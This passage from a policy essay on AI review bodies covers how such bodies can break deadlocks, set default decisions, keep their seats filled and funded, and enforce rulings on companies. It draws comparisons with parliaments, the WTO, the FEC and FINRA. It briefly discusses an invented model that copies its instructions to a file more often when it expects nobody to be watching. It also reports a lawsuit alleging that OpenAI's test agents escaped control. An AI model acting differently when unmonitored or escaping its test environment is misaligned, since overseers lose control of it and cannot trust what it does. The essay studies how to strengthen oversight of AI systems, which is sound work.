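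The British Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the House of Commons eventually overrule the House of Lords. Most kinds of public bill can become law if the Commons passes them in two successive sessions, about a year apart, even if the Lords rejects them both times. Parliament banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in this way in 2004. The Lords can make the Commons reconsider and explain itself, but a government with enough time and a loyal majority can wait and pass the bill again.

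A year is too long to wait for a decision about an AI model, because rivals may have overtaken it by then. An override after a few weeks could work for a limited release that the company can quickly reverse. The company's board would have to vote again after reading the reviewers' objections, and publish its reasons. The override should not cover publishing the model's weights. Similarly, the Commons can't use the Parliament Acts to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years.

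Australia's constitution allows a more drastic solution. If the Senate refuses a bill from the House of Representatives, the House passes it again at least three months later, and the Senate refuses it again, the governor-general can dissolve both chambers and call an election. If the new chambers still disagree, their members can meet and vote as one body. Australia has held only one such joint sitting, in August 1974, which passed six bills, including those for a national health insurance scheme. The High Court later struck down one of them because the House had not waited three months.

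Dissolution would be dangerous for AI review, because a company could provoke a deadlock to get rid of its reviewers. A joint sitting would be more useful. If one panel of five unanimously approves a model's release and the other rejects it by three votes to two, the release would pass a joint vote by seven to three. But the larger body usually wins a joint vote, and Australia's House has about twice as many members as its Senate. It would also make little sense to combine the votes of a technical panel and a public-interest panel, because they would have answered different questions.

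### Bringing in an outsider

According to OpenAI, it and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The companies had reason to disagree about this because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until that point, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

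The panel probably no longer matters, because the terms OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in April 2026 leave it little to decide. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, interprets the new terms as ending the clause.

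The companies could make the panel irrelevant on their own because it existed to settle their dispute. The public has an interest in AI safety reviews, so a company and its reviewers should not be able to cancel an expert ruling by private agreement. Experts also need a question they can answer, such as whether the model in the invented case makes the unexplained file more often when it expects nobody to be watching. The reviewers should decide whether the public should accept the remaining risk.

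If a company's board deadlocks, a court may be able to appoint someone to break it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian if a division among the directors threatens the company with irreparable harm and the stockholders can't end it. In 2015 the court appointed one for TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not work together. The custodian sold the company to one of them in 2018.

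That took years, and a custodian's normal task is to keep the business going. A disagreement between reviewers about danger to the public would not by itself meet the legal test. The procedure may be useful as a last resort if directors can't agree on who should run the company, but it is unsuitable for deciding whether to launch.

### Pauses that any engineer can start

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a project in which the US government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run. The order would go through one designated person, who could not refuse it. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

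The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. Staff might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour, and to its board and a senior government official a few hours later if the threat seemed credible. If nobody resolved the problem sooner, the board would decide whether to resume. The technical staff would first have to present a safety case, with a plan for emergencies that might arise once the project was using the model.

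The board would decide less risky, reversible matters, such as changes to reporting requirements, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority to resume training after a pause, put a new model into internal use, or pass other checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train much more advanced models before complete safety cases for them are possible, so she expects pauses to be necessary.

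Hastings-Woodhouse partly models the initial halt on Toyota's production line, where any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to stop it. A false alarm there wastes some production time. She acknowledges that a saboteur could do more damage to an AI project by stopping one run after another, and suggests requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour. Alternatively, staff could be allowed only to request a pause, but a dangerous model might then continue training while someone considered the request.

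The proposal's rules could conflict if the board deadlocked. Suppose three of five members wanted to resume and two wanted to extend the pause. The three would fall short of the supermajority needed to resume, but extending the pause would also need the board's approval, and only two members would vote for it. The charter could resolve this by letting a pause lapse unless senior staff or reviewers confirm it within a few days, and by keeping a confirmed pause in place until the board votes to resume.

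### Models already in use

The rule "no decision means stop" is clear when a model is waiting for approval, but it doesn't work for a model that thousands of customers already use. If the reviewers deadlock over whether to withdraw that model, nobody has ordered the company to stop, so the model stays in use. Requiring reviewers to approve every new step would not help either, because continuing to sell the model is not a new step.

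Approvals that expire would solve part of this problem. The EU gives some medicines for serious illnesses a conditional authorisation that lasts one year, which the manufacturer must apply to renew. An AI review body could approve a model for six months at a time. But renewals can become a formality, and the body should be able to act on a danger that appears in the second month without waiting for the renewal in the sixth.

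A rule modeled on the Iran snapback could address this danger. If two reviewers gave written notice of a serious new problem, the existing approval would lapse after 30 days unless the body voted to continue it. The company would then need that vote to keep selling the model, so it would no longer benefit from delay. To prevent abuse, an outside expert could reject a notice that contained no new evidence.

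Withdrawing a model suddenly can also hurt people, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to check prescriptions. The company could first restrict the model by accepting no new customers and removing its access to tools that might do damage. This would give essential users time to switch. If the company has already published the weights, the reviewers can only require it to warn users, stop distributing copies and help others defend against misuse.

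### A default for each decision

The table suggests defaults for a review body of five. The time limits are illustrative, and a body could reasonably choose others.

| Decision | If the reviewers reach no decision | Limit on the default |
|---|---|---|
| Begin training a more capable model | Training does not begin | The company can apply again with new evidence |
| Emergency pause | The pause lasts 72 hours | It then lapses unless two reviewers confirm it |
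| Restart after a confirmed pause | Training stays paused | The body must vote within 14 days of receiving a safety case |
| Put a new model into internal use | Only safety and security staff can use it, in a test environment | The body must vote within 14 days |
| Limited release on the company's own servers | The model stays unreleased | The body must vote on a compromise within 28 days |
| Publish the weights | The company keeps the weights private | None |
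| Keep selling a model after a serious warning | Restrictions begin at once, and the approval lapses after 30 days | Essential users get time to switch |
| Weaken a safety standard | The old standard stays | None |
| Tighten a standard after an accident | A temporary stricter standard applies | It ends after 90 days unless the body adopts it |
| Provide records or run a test for a reviewer | The company complies | Four of the five can reject the request within 24 hours |

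Most of these defaults favour caution, but a few limits protect the company. An emergency pause ends after 72 hours unless someone confirms it, and a stricter standard can't become permanent simply because the reviewers never discuss it again.

### An illustration of the procedure

The following timetable for the invented case is an illustration. Before the model arrived, the charter already required four of five votes for a full release and three for a limited release that the company could end at any time.

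- Monday 11 January 2027: The first vote is two for release, two against and one for waiting, so the model stays unreleased. Each member writes down his or her reasons and a test result that would change his or her vote.
- Wednesday 13 January: The members send the company their requests for records and new tests.
- Monday 25 January: The company has to deliver everything by today. Each day it is late moves all the later dates back by one day.
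- Thursday 28 January: An outside expert answers one factual question in writing. Does the model make the file when it is running out of space, or when it expects nobody to be watching? The expert, whom both sides accepted before the dispute began, may answer that the evidence doesn't show which.
- Monday 1 February: The members vote again on full release.
- Friday 5 February: If full release has failed, one member from each side and the member who wanted to wait propose terms for a limited release.
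- Monday 8 February: The members vote on those terms. Without three approvals the model stays unreleased, and the company can return only with new evidence or a changed model.

If the model copies its instructions to a file only when it is running out of space, the member who wanted to wait and one of the two opponents might join the two supporters on 1 February. Those four votes would let the company release the model three weeks after the first vote. If the model makes the file mainly when it expects no monitoring, even the two supporters might vote against release.

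The tests might also show no clear pattern. The behaviour occurs only in long tasks, so the compromise could limit the model to tasks of less than an hour. It could also limit the release to 500 customers and use software to check for new copies of the file. If the member who wanted to wait joined the two supporters, the limited release would pass by three votes to two. It would end on 9 April unless three members voted to renew it.

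In that situation one member effectively decides the outcome, so the company has a strong reason to lobby that member privately. The reviewers should disclose any contact they have with the company between votes. A release that is called limited should need four votes if the company could extend it to every customer a week later.

### Does holding give a minority a veto?

Under these rules, two of the five reviewers can stop a full release, which a company could fairly call a minority veto. But if the model were released unless four reviewers voted to stop it, two reviewers could guarantee its release. A body that requires more than a simple majority has to choose which minority prevails, and that choice depends on whether it would be worse to release an unsafe model or to hold back a safe one.

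A minority's objection is also evidence. In the earlier voting example, two rejections out of five left too much doubt about the model to justify releasing it.

In the illustration, the two members in the minority can't stop a limited release if the other three support it, and they have to name a result that would change their minds. The countries blocking the Iran sanctions committee, by contrast, can keep it from meeting for as long as they like. A charter can't force a reviewer to keep an open mind, so one who opposes every release could still demand a test that no model could pass. The outside expert could tell the other members if that was happening.

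### Rivals will not wait

A company could also object that a rival will release a comparable model before 8 February. It may lose customers and revenue by waiting four weeks, and if the rival has weaker safeguards, the delay could give that rival more influence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that companies within a single government project would not race one another, but that fear of a foreign adversary might still push the project to accept more risk.

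A rival's launch can make waiting more harmful, and the reviewers can allow for that, but it doesn't make the company's own model safer. In the voting example, a vote of three to two gives odds of 36 to 1 that the model is safe, and full release requires 100 to 1. For that vote to be enough, the rival's launch would have to make a false block nearly three times as bad, relative to a false approval, as it was before. The company should have to present evidence for an increase that large.

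If the evidence is good, the reviewers could hold the second vote earlier or assign more people to the tests. They shouldn't lower the number of votes required during a dispute, because the company could then use every rival's launch date to argue for a weaker rule. Because of the timetable, the company also knows on 11 January that the reviewers will vote on both full and limited release within four weeks if it delivers the records on time.

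## How can a review body be kept from being emptied or shut down?

A review body can stop working without anyone winning a vote against it. Whoever appoints its members can leave seats empty or dismiss people until too few remain for a quorum, and then a timetable for votes is no help. Whoever funds it can withhold the money. The reviewed party can stop sending it decisions, or declare an emergency and act before the reviewers meet. In February 2019, after Congress refused to pay for most of a wall on the Mexican border, President Trump declared a national emergency and took some of the money from the military's construction budget. Congress voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution.

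### The WTO's empty Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between governments in two stages. A temporary panel rules on the complaint, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every WTO member agrees to reject it, but it has no force while an appeal is pending. By contrast, a single government can block an appointment to the Appellate Body by objecting.

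The United States began blocking all new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017. The terms of two of its last three members ended on 10 December 2019, and it has heard no appeals since. The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples. The next month Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacant seats, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

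A government that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing to a body with no members. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) that such a case "goes into the void". She also called it a myth that the whole system has stopped. Governments do still bring cases, and they often settle them or accept the panel's ruling. The panels have survived partly because they have a better appointment rule. If the two sides can't agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them.

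In 2020 China, Brazil, the European Union and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators. By March 2026 it had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the promise matters more than the number of appeals. That is plausible, because a government that can't escape a ruling has more reason to settle. But the arrangement binds only those who join, and the United States has not. An AI developer in a dispute with its reviewers would be just as unlikely to accept a substitute, so it should have to name one in its charter beforehand.

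### The election commission without a quorum

The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to do anything important. It lost that quorum through resignations and a dismissal, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). One Republican left in January 2025 to work for the vice-president, and Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, a few weeks later. Another Republican resigned at the end of April, which left three members, one short of a quorum. A third Republican resigned in October.

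In its last 12 months with a quorum, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) closed 180 enforcement cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has closed none since losing its quorum. The staff still accept complaints, so the backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Nearly a third of those cases are close to the five-year limit for bringing them, as Greenwood reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). If the limit passes, the accused campaign in effect wins without anyone having looked at the evidence.

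Adav Noti, a former lawyer for the commission, told CBS News that the standstill had produced "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". The standstill also hurts people who want to obey the law. In April 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked whether she could spend campaign money on childcare while she voted, and an official replied that the commission could not advise her until it had a quorum.

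Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, and on 1 December a Senate committee sent their names to the full Senate. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have four members, two from each party. Every decision that requires four votes will then have to be unanimous, and one resignation would shut the commission down again. It will also have fewer staff. The commission estimates that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through staff departures in the 2026 financial year.

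### The privacy board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It can read classified files but can only advise. On 21 January 2025 a White House official told Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump dismissed them. The Democratic chair was already due to leave, so the five-seat board was left with one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and needed three for a quorum. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

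LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* records that a judge found the dismissals unlawful in May 2025 and ordered the board to reinstate both men. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order on 1 July. It reasoned in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the law creating the board does not restrict the president's power to remove members, and that the board does not judge cases, a role that might have implied some protection. The two men had warned that the board would lose its quorum without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still let the dismissals there stand for the time being.

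The lawyers for LeBlanc and Felten argue that Congress protected the board by giving members fixed, staggered terms and deleting a line that said they served at the president's pleasure (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)). The court put the case on hold while the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, and the lawyers were still making this argument in November 2026, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026). A court win can come too late to give a reviewer the job back. Felten could no longer return by then, because his term had ended in January 2025 and the law let him stay for one more year at most. If LeBlanc wins, he and Williams will still be one member short of a quorum unless the Senate confirms someone else.

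In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy that lets staff publish reports without one. In April 2026 the staff published a largely favourable report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union dismissed the report as the product of a single member who supports the administration. But another staff report that year found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. So the staff can still find fault with an agency, but no one inside the board now has the standing to disagree with Williams.

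The Slaughter ruling in June 2026 made it easier for presidents to empty such bodies. In July Trump dismissed two of the three remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines, and the third resigned. A White House official cited Slaughter as the authority for the dismissals, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). A body can also empty more slowly if departing members are not replaced. The privacy board had already lost its quorum once this way by early 2017, with little prospect of nominations to restore it, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

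### Keeping the seats filled

A charter can let members stay until a successor arrives, so that an appointer can't create a vacancy by doing nothing. The election commission has this rule, which let Weintraub stay for nearly 18 years after her last term ended in 2007, until Trump dismissed her. But the rule also lets an appointer who likes the present members keep them indefinitely. The privacy board prevents this by limiting the extra time to one year, after which the seat becomes vacant if no successor has arrived. Neither version helps if members resign or are dismissed.

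Staggered terms keep a body from losing most of its members on one date. Under the U.S. Code's *Organization of Commission*, for example, the nine-year terms of US trade commissioners expire 18 months apart. But staggering also means that a weak panel takes years to replace. It only deals with terms that run out, so it did not protect LeBlanc and Felten.

The most useful way to keep seats from staying empty is to let someone else fill them after a deadline. Under the United Nations' standard arbitration rules, if one side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask an outside authority to do it. An AI charter could give the company or its trustees 30 days to fill a seat and then pass the choice to, say, a national academy of engineering. OpenAI took about eleven months to fill the second director's seat required by its agreements with the attorneys general, and the seat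 was empty during the Hugging Face attack. The drawback is that the outside appointer becomes powerful and may know little about the work. It should have to choose from a list of people whom the company and the reviewers both vetted before a dispute could influence their opinions.

Alternates can fill an empty seat until a new member is appointed. American federal courts can seat up to six alternate jurors, who hear all the evidence and take over if a juror drops out. A review body of five could have two alternates who read everything and attend meetings but don't vote. The company would have to pay two more people and trust them with its secrets.

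### Letting the remaining members act

A charter could instead base the quorum on filled seats, so that a majority of the remaining members can act. Under that rule, the election commission's two Democrats could meet, and Williams could open investigations alone. But a president or chief executive who controls the vacancies would also control the majority, and could dismiss critics and get official approval from the rest. Counting only filled seats is reasonable when a member dies or falls ill, with a minimum of three members out of five. The quorum also has to match the voting rule, because if a release needs four approvals, a quorum of three can't approve it.

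Some bodies hand their powers to a smaller group before they lose their quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and unions, did this in December 2007. Its last two members then decided nearly 600 cases in 27 months, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that two members had no authority to do so. The board lost its quorum again in 2025 and regained it in January 2026. It has since said that its regional directors may keep using their delegated powers if the quorum lapses again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026).

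An AI review body could safely delegate the work needed to continue a review, such as collecting records, running tests and checking that a paused model stays paused. It should not delegate approval, because the company would then have a reason to leave the delegates in charge.

### Money, referrals and emergencies

In late 2019 the United States accepted the WTO's budget only after other members agreed to sharply cut spending on the Appellate Body. A review body can protect itself from such cuts by holding its money in advance, as Meta's Oversight Board does. But even an irrevocable fund runs down, and Meta had to promise the board another $150 million in 2022, which gave the company a new chance to set conditions. A charter could require the developer to keep two years of the reviewers' budget in trust and top it up every year, so that the reviewers could keep working for two years if the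 developer refused to pay. However, that money would sit unused, and the reviewers would have less reason to be thrifty.

A review body with funding and a full membership still has nothing to do if nobody sends it decisions. Its charter should therefore list decisions that go to it automatically, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally, releasing it, publishing its weights, or restarting after a pause. Some of these reviews will be routine and waste everyone's time. A company may also avoid review by describing a new model as an update to an old one. Triggers that an outsider can measure, such as the computing power used in training, are harder to avoid, and the reviewers should also be able to review any decision the list misses.

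Emergencies need a different rule, because some steps can't wait for a meeting. American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve urgent wiretaps of suspected foreign agents without a court order, but the government must apply for one within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretap stops and prosecutors generally can't use what it recorded. A developer could likewise let one on-call reviewer approve an urgent step, and the approval would lapse unless the full body confirmed it within a week. This works for pausing a model, restricting it or repairing a safeguard, but not for releasing a model, because the reviewers can't undo what users have already done with it. One person may also make a bad decision in a hurry, and the other members may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague by reversing it.

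### Making the company wait

All these rules are easier to enforce if the step under review has to wait until the body can sit. A company will want the seats filled if it needs a quorum to release a model, and otherwise has good reason to leave them empty. The privacy board's vacancies did not interrupt any surveillance, so the administration lost nothing by them. At the WTO, vacancies delay the ruling, which benefits the government that lost.

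If a company cannot release models while its review body is unable to meet, anyone who can prevent a meeting, including the reviewers themselves, can block its releases. The rule is therefore fair only if it comes with a deadline and an outside party to appoint reviewers. It also does little about a model that is already on sale. The charter could forbid the company to expand that model's use until the body can meet again, and let the reviewer on call order restrictions.

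### When the whole committee resigns

Suppose the company in the invented case must deliver its records by Monday 25 January 2027 but withholds the staff messages about the unexplained file. The next day, all five reviewers resign in protest. Without rules for mass resignations, the company could say it no longer has a review committee and release the model. Axon's ethics board resigned in much the same way, and only the public outcry stopped the project.

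A better charter would keep the model unreleased. The two alternates, already familiar with the evidence, would take their seats on Wednesday. They would be one short of a quorum, so they could not approve anything, but they could keep the tests running and press for the messages. Because a mass resignation is urgent, the outside appointer would skip the usual 30 days and fill the other three seats by 9 February. If it missed that date, a second appointer named in the charter would choose the members. The new members would get two weeks to read the file and vote by 23 February, about three weeks later than the original timetable allowed.

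The company might hope that new reviewers will be easier to persuade. So the new members should inherit the old ones' requests for records, along with their written reasons for resigning, and the two weeks should not start until the messages arrive. Reviewers who expect to lose the vote might also resign to delay the release. This would delay it by three weeks at most, and they would lose their seats. A charter could also require a month's notice, but that wouldn't ensure that reviewers who want to leave read a safety case carefully.

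If nobody on the list will serve, that would be a strong warning about the company. The substitute named in its charter, perhaps another developer's review body, would then take the case. Any substitute from a rival would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

### Who can stop the reviewers?

A company could object that a body with guaranteed money, guaranteed members and the power to stop a launch answers to nobody. The United States made a serious version of this complaint about the Appellate Body. WTO members can overrule its interpretations with a three-quarters majority, but they never have. If the United States was right about the 56 rulings, it had no practical way to correct them, and blocking appointments was the only pressure that worked. That doesn't justify depriving every other member of appeals for seven years, but it does suggest that people will try to shut down a reviewer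 if they have no milder way to hold it to account.

The mildest safeguard is to limit each reviewer to a single term of perhaps six years. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. Reviewers who can't be reappointed can't be threatened this way, but the body loses them just as they become good at the work.

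Removal for cause deals with individual misconduct, such as leaking secrets, hiding a financial interest or repeatedly missing meetings. The charter should list the grounds for removal and exclude a member's votes from them. Protection from removal is weak if the party that wants a member gone also judges the evidence. In August 2025, for example, Trump said he had cause to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve because of allegations about her mortgages, which she denied. An arbitrator could instead decide within a month, with the member suspended in the meantime only if accused of leaking.

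Sunset clauses end a body on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Some American advisory boards expire after two years by default, according to a note to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. This clears away committees that have outlived their purpose, but it also lets the reviewed party get rid of a reviewer by failing to renew it. A sunset clause can instead apply to the power under review. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, so the government had to ask Congress to renew it even though the privacy board had no quorum. If an AI review body has a sunset clause, a five-year term would be more sensible than a two-year one, and the body should survive until it has finished any review under way.

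Outside audits are the best way to address the worry that reviewers are careless or obstructive. In the United States, inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct in government departments, and every three years another inspector general's office checks their audit work. Auditors of an AI review body could examine how long its decisions took, whether its requests for records had a purpose, and how well its members did on test cases with known faults. They should publish their findings but have no power to reverse decisions, because otherwise the company would treat them as a court of appeal.

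Someone still has to be able to close the body if it fails. The company's board and the outside appointer could do this jointly, after giving a year's notice and publishing their reasons.

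## How does review change when it covers companies instead of a government?

Select committees, second chambers and the US privacy board all exist to check a government. They depend on elections, courts, public records and a constitution that the government can't rewrite alone. They also depend on the government being unable to move its work to another country. All of these safeguards are weaker for companies, so a review body copied from a legislature may have the same formal powers but be much easier to ignore.

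### Who can change the rules

A president who resents congressional investigations can't abolish Congress's power to hold them, because that would take a constitutional amendment, which normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Britain has no such barrier, but a government trying to abolish select committees would still need MPs to vote for it in public.

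A Delaware corporation can usually amend its charter if the directors propose a change and a majority of the voting stock approves it, and both groups may want the reviewer gone. Investors can also make their funding conditional on a change. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI and could put in less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). The plan at that time would have ended the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit kept formal control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a say because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Most other developers did not begin as charities, so no outsider has the same say over their charters.

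### Votes and lawsuits

An MP who is too lenient with a bad government can lose the next election. But shareholders elect most companies' directors, and the people a dangerous model would hurt have no vote unless they own stock. Customers can punish a company faster than voters can punish a government because they can leave at any time, but they need to know that something is wrong. OpenAI's customers could not have left in protest at the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because the company ran them in private.

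Courts can make even a president obey a reviewer. In July 1974, the US Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to give a prosecutor tapes of his conversations. He complied, and resigned about two weeks later. But an AI company that ignores its own ethics board often breaks no law or contract, so a court has no grounds to make it comply.

Directors have a duty of oversight under Delaware law. In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. The case settled for $60 million. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI company take a legal risk if they have no way of hearing about dangerous tests.

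This duty is weak, though. Directors need only make a good-faith effort to set up a system and respond to the warnings it produces, so a poor system is usually enough. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company instead of the people it harmed.

### Records and relocation

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, and a court can order the agency to release them. The law makes exceptions, including one for trade secrets that companies have given the government, but the agency has to justify relying on an exception. A company's records are its property, and an outsider usually has no right to see them. A reviewer of companies therefore needs a written right of access before any dispute begins.

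A company can also respond to a reviewer's decision by moving to another jurisdiction, which a government ministry can't do. In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, both Tesla and SpaceX moved their legal home to Texas. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI has promised to stay in the state. But a company can use the possibility of relocation as an argument even if it stays. In a letter about California's AI policy, OpenAI (2025) warned against a liability regime that might push smaller developers out of the state. It also argued that national bodies could carry out safety tests that "a state simply cannot do", because some tests require secret information.

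The second point is fair. The first matters less than it seems, because a state can regulate anyone who sells to its residents, wherever the seller is based, and few developers would give up California's customers. But a law that covers only sales would miss internal tests, which a company could run in another state.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over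 Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure counts cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks.

The suit also shows how hard it is to get a company's records, even for a state with subpoenas. California says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company had found. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

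One of California's two claims uses the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it tested its models under constant oversight, the state can argue that it misled people. This lets a court enforce a voluntary safety promise, even though neither claim relies on a law that requires AI companies to have their tests reviewed. But enforcing such promises also gives every other developer a reason to promise less.

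The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on what OpenAI promised. The state must show that the company's conduct endangered a considerable number of people and that the harm outweighed the social value of the tests. California courts have used this law to make paint companies pay to clean up lead paint, but in 2021 a California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. It is unclear how a court will treat an AI company that says it was testing its models to make them safer.

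The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for instance by counting each misled customer as a violation. The state's more important demand is for a court order that, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. A judge could supervise compliance for years, and could also require someone outside the research team to approve the restart of any test that staff had stopped.

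Private groups are trying to use the same law against the rest of the industry. Four days before the state sued, they filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that the conduct cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a threat.

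### What can make a company obey

A review body needs somebody outside the company who can enforce its decisions. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can do this. In September 2025, MLex reported, they told its board that safe deployment was part of its charitable mission and would be "required and enforced by our respective offices". But an agreement with a company depends on the official who enforces it. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California branch has already asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the terms he accepted from OpenAI.

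A statute binds every developer it covers, and a company can't cancel it. Legislators have to define those developers in advance, and the definition can go out of date before they next meet. In the United States, Congress can override a state statute.

Licences are the strongest tool because a company can't operate without one. A regulator that can withdraw a licence seldom has to sue for access to records. But a regulator may never dare close a company that serves millions of people, so the law should also allow smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new customers.

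A contract requiring review can be in place within weeks. A cloud provider could refuse to run a developer's new model until a review body has approved it, and an insurer or a large customer could require the same approval. The developer and the other company could usually agree to cancel such a contract, so it should give the review body the right to sue and state that the companies can't remove that right without the body's consent.

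### One reviewer for rival companies

In the invented case, one argument against waiting was that a rival would launch soon. If the same body reviewed both companies under the same standard, the company could wait for an explanation of the file without automatically losing the market to the rival. The body could also check whether the rival's model wrote similar files.

The usual model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers, who fund it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes its rules cannot switch to a competing regulator. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business.

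The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can then go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because otherwise a private body would be putting companies out of business on its own authority. An AI standards body with the power to stop releases would face the same objection.

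FINRA's record is mixed. After the enormous frauds by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, a committee of its own board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had missed chances to investigate. They had received credible warnings about Stanford years earlier. Compulsory membership and government supervision gave FINRA the power to examine firms, but catching fraud still depended on its staff recognising the signs.

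### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body similar to FINRA. (He left that job in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Review would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for models released in the United States once the process had proved itself.

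Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy researchers, analyse the proposal most closely in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They consider a FINRA-style body under the SEC reasonable, but say the proposal does not specify how the body would be funded, whether developers would have to give it access, or how it would handle secret findings.

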